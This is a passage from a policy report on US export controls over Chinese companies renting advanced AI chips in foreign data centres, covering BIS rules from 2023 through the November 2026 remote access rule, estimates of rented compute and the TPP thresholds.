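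The plan has held up only in part. A lease can be ended even where the operator is foreign, since Datasection's contracts let it drop its customer if US rules change. But the threshold looks much too high. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta would need about 21 months to reach it, on the assumptions used earlier for that cluster, though ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would need only about six weeks. Rental prices have also fallen. At the rate of about $1.60 per chip-hour that Tencent had reportedly agreed to pay Oracle, the 60-day run would cost about $110 million.

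Heim and Egan also relied on an executive order that required American developers to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump later revoked it. A provider's ability to watch its customers is of little use to the government if nobody has to report anything. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the public learned that Shenzhen University had used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

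Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, adds several newer arguments for restraint. One is that American law lets US intelligence agencies collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so a Chinese developer on an American cloud might reveal what it is building. This benefit is smallest in third countries, where Chinese companies rent the most computing power. Tan thinks they probably prefer data centres there because US agencies find it harder to collect intelligence from them.

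Cutting off rented computing power would hurt Chinese developers quickly, but Washington can do it only once, so Tan suggests it could make sense to save the move for a more dangerous moment. But the threat weakens as China makes more of its own chips, and Chinese companies keep every model they train in the meantime.

Retaliation is a more serious objection. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China then imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earth exports, though Tan notes that US tariffs were also a reason. Both governments then suspended their measures for a year. After BIS announced its remote access rule in November 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures but did not specify them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

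The industry's main argument, made by Nvidia, is that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips are reluctant to rewrite it for Huawei's, and every Chinese company that Nvidia turns away is a potential customer for its Chinese rivals. Data centre operators might also switch to Chinese chips if checking customers becomes expensive enough. For now they could hardly do so, because Chinese suppliers are severely short of AI chips to export.

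Supporters of equal treatment reply that dependence has not slowed the Chinese developers, and that access gives them time to catch up. Beijing's conduct also counts against Nvidia's argument, because it has restricted imports of the H200 to promote Chinese chips, even though Washington allows them. If China is going to replace American chips anyway, unrestricted rentals can at most delay the change.

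The revenue at stake is disputed. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rule would have no effect because so many other customers were waiting for chips.

### What does cutting off access achieve?

The value of being able to end a lease depends heavily on what the customer is using the chips for.

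Suppose a training run takes 90 days and the provider cuts off the customer on day 60. Developers save copies of the unfinished weights at intervals so that a fault does not wipe out the whole run. If the customer has downloaded a recent copy and can find other chips, it can continue training and loses mostly time. If the cut-off comes on day 91, the customer has finished training and loses nothing of that model. It can run the model at home on Chinese-made chips, as The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) explains.

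Cutting off a customer prevents it from training its next model on the same chips, which matters because models become outdated quickly and developers keep needing new ones. But a government worried about a particular model has to act before training ends, and preferably before it starts. Chinese companies have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan. A lease that long probably covers most of a chip's useful life, so unless somebody ends it early, it gives the customer nearly as much computing power as a purchase would.

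**Serving users.** A company that runs a chatbot needs chips every hour of the day, and its users notice at once if it loses them. It still has its weights and can move the service to other chips, but in the meantime it loses revenue and possibly customers. The case for lighter treatment is strongest for this use, because the government can allow the service and still stop it later. However, the customer could also use the cluster to train a model at night or between contracts, and the provider would have to detect this.

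**Military and intelligence work.** Tan distinguishes tasks that need chips on site from tasks that do not. Autonomous weapons and armies making real-time battlefield decisions cannot depend on a connection to a data centre in another country. But intelligence analysis can run in the cloud, as can the training of a model that later goes into a weapon.

Ending a lease would interrupt military analysis running on rented chips but would not remove a trained model from a weapon. China's armed forces are unlikely to put secret data on machines that American agencies might be able to search. They are more likely to benefit indirectly, when a civilian company trains a model abroad and supplies it to them. Refusing service to companies on the Entity List would stop such a supplier only if officials had already identified it.

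For training, then, the power to cut off access is a poor substitute for deciding in advance who may rent a large cluster. Officials would still have to decide how large a cluster must be before renting it requires a licence, and whether to refuse every Chinese company or examine each one.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

The effect of a restriction also depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, which nobody outside the industry knows. Researchers estimate it in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. The unit ignores memory, so it is a poor measure of some chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100 but may be better at running a finished model for users.

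The most detailed estimate is Aqib Zakaria's, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026). It adds up four sources of supply:

| Source of computing power | Estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips that Chinese companies bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
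| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, Chinese companies have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home, and renting abroad adds about 56% to that.

The estimate for rented chips comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. Zakaria assigned a range of plausible sizes to each known cluster or group of data centres, drew random values from those ranges many thousands of times, and took the median result. He also multiplied the total by a factor for undiscovered deals, which is necessarily a guess. Such results can change substantially with new information. In his similar simulation for smuggling, news of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of chips raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

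Deals with published chip counts make up only a small part of the total. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta, Datasection's first 15,000 and ByteDance's planned cluster with Aolani come to roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents, if one Blackwell chip equals 2.5 H100s. Less is known about much of the rest, and Zakaria's largest single uncertainty is the size of a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor.

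He also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That seems wrong for a single cluster, because the chips exchange data within the building and the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The delay is a better argument against combining clusters in several countries for one run.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead set lower and upper limits. The lower limit, 670,000 H100-equivalents, is the total of the rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed. For the upper limit, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips left 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that leading US developers use left 11 million. After a closer look at the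 smaller buyers, she put the amount available for rent at about 9 million. Because this includes capacity available to customers everywhere, it is a ceiling on China's share, not an estimate of it. King thinks the true number is probably near 670,000, if the reports are accurate.

In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, uses King's lower figure and says that renting could add about 60% to China's computing power. This implies that China has only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents at home. With ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million, the same rentals would add 37%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips alone at 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If ChinaTalk's table used that figure, the same rentals would add about a third. The differences between these percentages therefore come at least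 as much from estimates of what China has at home as from estimates of what it rents.

Nick Corvino tried to check the total from the demand side in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. He estimated that China's chatbots, business software, video services, surveillance systems and other uses need the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. He raised this to 431,000 to allow for chips that sit idle between requests, then added 128,000 for training. He divided the sum by 20%, his estimate of the share of all China's chips that are working at any moment, and got the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s.

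This matches Zakaria's total, but only weakly confirms it, because the estimate depends on the share of chips assumed to be working. If 10% are working, the estimate is 5.6 million, and if 30% are, it is 1.9 million. Corvino also seems to allow for idle chips twice. An average of about 271,000 chips are at work over the year in his model, including training, and dividing that by 20% gives only about 1.4 million. His result also describes chips that China has bought, whereas more than a third of Zakaria's total is rented.

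Renting is therefore a major source of computing power for Chinese companies, probably equal to between a third and three-fifths of what they have in China. Both ChinaTalk and King want cloud providers to report who their customers are, which would remove most of the guesswork from this estimate.

### Selling the H200 to China

While Congress was working on a bill to restrict rentals, the Trump administration made some purchases easier. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said selling it under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is close to Nvidia's argument.

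The Bureau of Industry and Security began its case-by-case review on 15 January 2026. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity needed for them
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States
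- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test a sample from each shipment there
- the Chinese buyer will check its own customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The exporter must also list any remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places. So in January 2026 a Chinese company buying H200s had to account for its cloud customers, while a Malaysian company renting out much better Blackwell chips did not.

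The easier treatment applies only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and they are presumably subject to a 25% tariff on the way in, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Beijing was reportedly worried that chips passing through American territory might have hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*.

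BIS still presumed it would refuse licences for restricted companies' sites outside China. Tencent could therefore hope for a licence to install H200s in Shenzhen, but not in its own data centre in Singapore.

The November rule on rentals made the mismatch larger. Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that under the new rule, a foreign data centre needs a licence to give a restricted company access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. That is about 750 H200s, so a company could be cleared to buy a hundred times as many chips as it could rent abroad without a new licence.

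This makes some sense, because the unlicensed rentals had included Blackwell chips, which Washington never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. But the rental threshold also applies to H200s. Heim and Egan's reasoning would favor looser rules for renting H200s than for selling them, because rented access can be cut off after it is granted, while chips already in China can't be recalled.

Few H200s reached China at first. Reuters reported in May 2026 that Nvidia had not delivered any to the ten companies, and an official statement in July described shipments so far as minimal. Sales were larger later in the year, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That figure covers all Hopper-generation products, not just the H200 (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Several major Chinese internet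 companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion, which would be only $4,000 per chip, about a tenth of what Indosat paid per Blackwell chip. Unless the reported number is too high, Nvidia must have recorded most of the chips in another quarter or as sales to somewhere else.

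On 17 November Kress announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. BIS had announced its restrictions on rentals the day before, so Chinese companies lost their main legal supply of new Nvidia chips at home just as they faced a licence requirement for large rentals abroad.

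## What did regulators try before November 2026, and why did the gap stay open?

BIS announced its restrictions on rentals three years after it first wrote that renting might undermine the chip controls. In between, the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for cloud customers but does not appear to have finished the rule. BIS then issued a much larger rule on chips and AI models, but dropped plans to enforce it two days before companies had to comply. The guidance it published at the same time set legal limits only where training might serve weapons or military intelligence.

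### Identity checks for American clouds

BIS's first response, in its 2023 rule, put no duty on anyone. The agency only voiced concern about renting and said it was still evaluating a response, according to Sheppard Mullin's lawyers in Mondaq. A cautious provider could take this as a warning and write an exit clause into its contracts, as Datasection later did, but it had no reason to turn customers away. ByteDance's first lease from Aolani and Tencent's from Datasection both began more than a year after the rule.

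The Commerce Department next proposed a rule in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) relied on two executive orders instead of the export control statute. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021 to address foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators could identify the attackers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added AI training and foreign resellers of American cloud services.

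Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate many kinds of transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Because IEEPA is not limited to items that move or change hands, the department did not have to argue that renting out a computer was an export.

Under the proposal, a US provider of IaaS would have had to:

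- collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses
- verify the identity of foreign customers, and of any foreign individual who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it
- make its foreign resellers carry out the same checks
- report to the department when it knew that a deal could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks.

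Providers could design their own checks, as long as these gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The department could exempt a provider from the identity checks if the provider had a good enough programme against abuse. The department expected to give providers up to a year to comply once the rule was final.

The definition of a reportable model was broad and included models that could help with social engineering, finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. Almost any capable language model can write a convincing phishing email, so in practice what providers reported would have depended on the size of the training run. The department left the size threshold for later. Biden's order had set a provisional one of 10²⁶ operations, the same figure that Heim and Egan had proposed to BIS.

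Of the known deals, the proposal best fits ByteDance's rental from Oracle inside the United States. Oracle would have had to verify its customer's identity and report any large enough training run, but it could have kept renting out the chips. The department could have ordered a provider to refuse or restrict foreign accounts only after an investigation and a finding about malicious cyber activity, which does not include training a commercial chatbot. The rule would mostly have produced information, reducing the guesswork about how much Chinese companies rent.

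The identity check also did not fit export controls well. It covered the individuals who owned or controlled the customer, but the chip controls depend on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters. A provider might have completed the check without learning where that was.

A bigger weakness was that the proposal covered only American providers and companies reselling their services. It would not have applied to Indosat, Datasection or Aolani, which are foreign companies renting out their own chips. The department also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers, so if Oracle served ByteDance in Malaysia through a Malaysian subsidiary, the rule would not have covered that contract.

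Industry had asked for that exclusion. The department had received 21 comments on an earlier notice in September 2021, and several commenters argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the 2021 order. Commenters also warned that compliance would be expensive and might conflict with European privacy law, that skilled hackers would get past identity checks, and that foreign customers might switch to providers headquartered abroad.

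The point about hackers is weaker for AI training. Someone who rents one server for a week can use a false name, but a customer that commits hundreds of millions of dollars to thousands of chips is harder to hide. It is still possible, since Datasection's accounts name only an intermediary. The warning about foreign providers has held up better, since Chinese companies now rent most of their overseas computing power in third countries. A rule covering only American clouds would probably have pushed more of them there.

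Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule seems to have followed. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, the basis for the training reports and the resellers' checks. The revocation left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could in principle still finish the part of the rule on American providers' customers.

### Licences for the whole world

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its next rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Until then, sellers needed a licence for certain destinations and for restricted companies. The new rule required one for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, and then created exceptions.

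BIS wanted to be able to examine risky sales wherever they happened, because Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries almost anywhere. A licence requirement also lets the agency set conditions on renting. Chips bound for most of the Middle East already needed licences, which usually barred companies headquartered in China from using the chips in person or over a network, according to another law firm's analysis in Mondaq. BIS could not attach such a condition to a sale in Malaysia or Japan, because the seller did not need a licence.

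The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Australia, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, came first. Companies located and headquartered there could get chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. For China and the other countries in Group D:5, and for Macau, BIS kept its presumption that it would refuse. Everywhere else, from Malaysia and India to Israel and Iceland, a buyer had several routes:

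| Route for countries in the middle group | Limit | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per customer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
| National validated end user | 633 million TPP per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
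| Universal validated end user | No more than 7% of the company's AI computing power in any one of these countries, and 25% in all of them together | Depends on the company |

A validated end user is a company that BIS vets in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without a separate licence each time. The universal version was for data-centre companies with headquarters in the first group. An American company with universal status also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. The national version was for companies from anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau, and it covered one country at a time. BIS set its allowances to stay about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. A country's limit on ordinary licences could double if its government gave Washington security assurances.

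These limits would have changed several of the deals described earlier. A Blackwell chip has a TPP of about 36,000 by BIS's formula, so the 2,304 chips in Jakarta total 83 million, three times the yearly allowance for small orders. Indosat would have needed a licence or validated status, and BIS could have asked who would use the chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia totals about 1.3 billion TPP, more than the country's entire limit for ordinary licences, so Aolani would have needed validated status.

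As a condition of validated status, the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, barred a company from training a model above a certain size as a cloud service for any customer headquartered outside the first group. The company could still rent out chips for running finished models. It could also fine-tune an existing large model (train it further for a particular purpose) if that took no more than 25% of the original training.

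The first group had a similar condition, which might well have stopped Tencent's lease in Japan and Australia. To buy chips without a licence, Datasection would have had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before giving companies from outside the group cloud access "sufficient to train" one of these large models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations. At 35% utilisation, 15,000 Blackwell chips would reach it in a little over three months, and Tencent reportedly has the use of most of that number for three years. Datasection signed its first contract in July 2025, two months after the rule's compliance date. If BIS had been enforcing the rule, Datasection would probably have had to ask permission first or find another customer.

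Small operators had much more freedom. To use the yearly allowance, a buyer had to certify that it was staying within the limit, but did not have to certify that it would keep Chinese customers off the machines. The Malaysian company with 1,000 H100s could have bought them all under the allowance and rented them to a company in Beijing, as before. A full year's allowance of 1,700 H100s would be enough to train DeepSeek-V3, China's best-known model of that winter, in about nine weeks, although BIS correctly described the amount as well below what the most advanced models needed.

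### How training a model became an export

The conditions on new chips could not apply to chips already in data centres. BIS regulated the rental of those chips indirectly, by controlling the file that the computing produces rather than the computing itself.

The argument has five steps:

1. BIS created a new entry on its control list, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It covered the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the developer had published them. A model's weights thus became a controlled item, like a chip or a technical manual.
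2. BIS extended its rules on foreign-made products to these weights, so that a model trained on advanced American chips in Malaysia was subject to the EAR even if it had never been in the United States.
3. Sending such weights from Malaysia to Beijing was therefore a reexport and needed a licence.
4. A company that pays to train a model normally wants the file. BIS told providers to treat training for a customer headquartered outside the first group of countries as creating a "substantial risk" that the weights would leave without a licence.
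5. If that happened, the provider would have helped the customer break the law.

The last two steps come from a "red flag", the export control term for a warning sign that a company must look into before going ahead. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a provider in this position "will have aided and abetted" the violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for any licence the export needed.

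If ByteDance had wanted to train a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations on Aolani's machines, the rental would still have been a service. But Aolani would have known that its customer had its headquarters in China, that the model was over the threshold, and that ByteDance could copy the weights to Beijing in a few hours. It could hardly have claimed afterwards that it didn't expect the export. Sheppard Mullin calls this a presumption that effectively restricted cloud services for Chinese customers. That description is fair, although the provider's only formal duty was to ask questions.

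This approach was also consistent with BIS's January 2009 letter. The provider was still not the exporter of its customer's data, but it now risked liability for aiding the exporter's violations.

But it left out a lot. A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations did not count, and neither did renting chips to run a model for users. BIS also did not control published weights, and many Chinese developers publish theirs, as DeepSeek did with V3. A customer that planned to release its model could therefore argue that it would not need a license, at least once the model was released. The presumption was strongest against a Chinese company training a very large model whose weights it did not plan to publish.

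The warning sign also covered many customers that Washington had no objection to. It applied to any company headquartered outside the first group, so a provider would have had to question an Israeli or Indian developer in the same way as a Chinese one.

### The reversal of May 2025

The Diffusion Rule had a compliance date of 15 May 2025. On 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement.

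Chipmakers had led the public campaign against the rule, according to Sheppard Mullin, but companies building data centres in Malaysia, Brazil and India had also lobbied against it. Friendly countries resented being placed in the middle group, which included much of the European Union, and the rule gave them no clear way to move up. These complaints were mostly about the country limits. BIS could probably have dropped those limits and kept the conditions on renting, but it suspended both.

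It published guidance on the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) described three activities that might need a licence when they involved training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another Group D:5 country:

- supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider that will do the training
- changing the use or user of chips that a cloud provider already has, so that they do the training
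- supporting the training in some other way, if the supporter is a "US person".

The second of these might have closed the gap if it had applied regardless of what the company knew. It suggests that a data centre might carry out a transfer (in-country) merely by using its chips for a new customer, which is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2009. All three activities carried the additional condition that the company have "knowledge" that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Companies may not deliberately avoid finding out, but they can know that a customer is Chinese without knowing that it works for the intelligence services.

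BIS also warned that it might add a foreign company to the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if the company had not broken a rule.

A companion document, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven warning signs for chip sellers. Most concern smuggling, such as a buyer with no website, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough electricity and cooling for the servers. One deals directly with renting and covers any cloud provider that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS also advised sellers to check whether a new customer had been founded after the chip controls began in October 2022, as Megaspeed was in 2023.

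Sellers were to give extra scrutiny to data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so INF Tech's 32 racks need about 4 megawatts before cooling. That cluster alone would not have reached the threshold, but ByteDance's 500 racks, at about 60 megawatts, would have exceeded it.

The document suggested as best practice that sellers get a written statement from each cloud provider that it was not giving Chinese companies access to train AI models. This went beyond what the law required. A provider might refuse to sign because it had a lawful lease with ByteDance. The seller would then have to investigate, and if it found no sign of weapons or military intelligence work, it could ship the chips.

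Sheppard Mullin concluded that the loophole appeared to be open again. Without the Diffusion Rule, there would be no controlled weights for a provider to help export and no certificate about customers. BIS had suggested in 2023 that its older chip rules did not cover renting. The guidance applied only to military and weapons uses, so the lawyers found no rule against leasing chips to train a commercial chatbot.

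Other lawyers were more cautious. The second analysis in Mondaq agreed that BIS had not declared training for Chinese companies a violation in itself, but said any such training was now a warning sign requiring further checks. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* went further, arguing that the guidance itself gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger a licence requirement. The strictest of these readings might have worried a large American supplier with a compliance department, but it did little to deter the operators, as Datasection's contract of that July shows.

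The military condition also requires sellers to find out whether the chips will be put to military use, which they mostly can't. The same general-purpose model can answer customer complaints and summarise intercepted messages, and a chip seller in California, two companies removed from the user, is poorly placed to tell which it will do. To stop military use through rentals, BIS would have needed either a rule based on who the customer was or much better information about what customers did.

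### A rule in force that nobody enforced

The promised replacement took eighteen months, and in the meantime the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. On 12 May 2026, in response to a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule. BIS should therefore have submitted the order to Congress before it took effect, but had not.

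The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and advised companies to keep checking their deals against it, because the government has five years to bring a case. The GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, and a company that had relied on BIS's announcement would have had a good defence. Still, a provider training a very large model for a Chinese customer in the summer of 2026 was ignoring a warning sign that was still in the regulations.

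The suspension also created doubt about the 2023 headquarters test, which the Diffusion Rule had moved to a different section of the EAR (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still required licences. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that the November 2023 requirement still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). The restriction that Nvidia then acted on therefore dated from 2023. For a year, some in the industry had been unsure whether even the controls on Chinese buyers abroad still applied.

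By 26 February 2026, BIS had sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House budget office for review, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). BIS did not formally rescind the Diffusion Rule until 19 November. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rescission removed the control on model weights, the exception for the first group of countries, the allowance for small orders, and the validated status for data centres.

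Changes of policy explain much of the delay, since the Trump administration revoked an order behind the 2024 proposal and suspended the Diffusion Rule. But the designs also differed greatly in how much they would have caught:

| Attempt | Who had a duty | Trigger | Known deals it would have affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2023 | Nobody | None | None | BIS went on considering a response |
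| Proposal of January 2024 | US cloud providers and, through them, foreign resellers | A foreign customer; a large training run | ByteDance's rental from Oracle in the United States, which Oracle would have had to check and perhaps report | Apparently never final |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chip sellers and buyers; cloud providers | A chip sale anywhere; training a closed model with 10²⁶ operations or more | INF Tech in Jakarta, Tencent in Osaka and Sydney, ByteDance in Malaysia | Suspended in May 2025, rescinded in November 2026 |
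| Guidance of May 2025 | Chip sellers, cloud providers and US persons | Knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use | None, on the public evidence | Ordinary commercial rental stayed open |

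## How does the November 2026 remote access rule work?

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 19 November 2026, still regulates hardware, at least in form. A company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives restricted companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence before it starts renting them out in this way.

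The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote access rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the public can comment afterwards. Its stated purpose, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The restriction on renting is in a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, § 744.24. Other parts of the rule require licences for most chip shipments to five countries and tighten the controls on chip foundries.

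### What needs a licence

The text of § 744.24, as quoted in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), requires a licence when all of the following are true:

- A company exports, reexports or transfers (in-country) an advanced chip, a computer containing such chips, or related software or technology.
- The item is going to a data centre that "is providing or will provide access to more than 12,000,000 'aggregate TPP'".
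- That access is to or for companies that have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time.

The section covers AI chips (control list entry 3A090), computers containing them (4A090), and products that contain the same kind of chip but that BIS lists elsewhere, for example because they use encryption. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

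Companies cannot avoid the rule by building the server abroad. The usual *de minimis* exemption covers foreign-made products with little American content, but companies cannot rely on it if they know at any point in the supply chain that the product will end up in a prohibited use.

The section applies to data centres in any foreign country, whether they are in Johor, Osaka or Frankfurt. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for foreign data centres run by American companies, so Oracle's sites in Malaysia are covered. The section does not apply to data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips installed there have never been exported, and that a transfer (in-country) can only happen within a foreign country. ByteDance's rental from Oracle inside the United States would therefore still not need a licence under § 744.24.

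BIS kept its 2023 headquarters test for deciding which customers the rule covers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 countries in Group D:5, including China, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. Hong Kong counts as part of China. In practice the rule mostly affects Chinese companies, because few companies in the other countries rent hundreds of AI chips.

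The quoted wording describes the data centre that receives the chips, not the customer who will use them. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt already rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company and orders one more server for a German hospital. On a literal reading, the seller needs a licence for the hospital's server too. An operator with one large Chinese customer could find it harder to buy chips for its other customers. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they supply to restricted companies from the rest.

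A Chinese company needs permission for a large rental, but BIS will review applications case by case, without presuming denial. Direct sales to restricted companies still face a presumption of denial, apart from the limited route for the H200 and weaker chips, as Katten notes. BIS has therefore accepted part of the argument for treating rentals more lightly. The EAR's standing licence exceptions do not apply unless BIS provides otherwise. The section's one exclusion is for systems that only recommend products or content.

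### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

BIS did not convert the threshold into numbers of chips. National Law Review did:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

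To estimate what such a cluster could train, TPP has to be turned back into speed. TPP is speed multiplied by bit length, so on the 16-bit numbers common in training, 12 million TPP corresponds to 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. This works for the H100 and the B200, which have about the same TPP on 16-bit numbers as on shorter ones. Assume 35% utilisation, as for INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, and a year of uninterrupted work:

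7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.35 × 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The total is 5.9 × 10²⁴ at 25% utilisation and 1.1 × 10²⁵ at 45%. Training partly on 8-bit numbers would raise the total, while failed runs and experiments would use up some of it.

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a cluster at the threshold could train a model of that size in a little under five months. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on the same cluster would take more than four and a half years, and a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for model weights in the Diffusion Rule, would take about twelve. A restricted company as efficient as DeepSeek can therefore still rent, without a licence, enough computing power to train a model that would have been among the best in the world at the end of 2024. It cannot rent enough in one data centre to train a much larger model before that model is out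 of date.

The threshold is stricter for the B300. It has a higher TPP than the B200 because it does 4-bit arithmetic faster, which developers mostly use to run finished models. The two chips are about equally fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so a customer limited to 222 B300s gets about a third less ordinary training capacity than one limited to 333 B200s.

All the large third-country deals described earlier are far above the threshold:

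| Deal | Approximate aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
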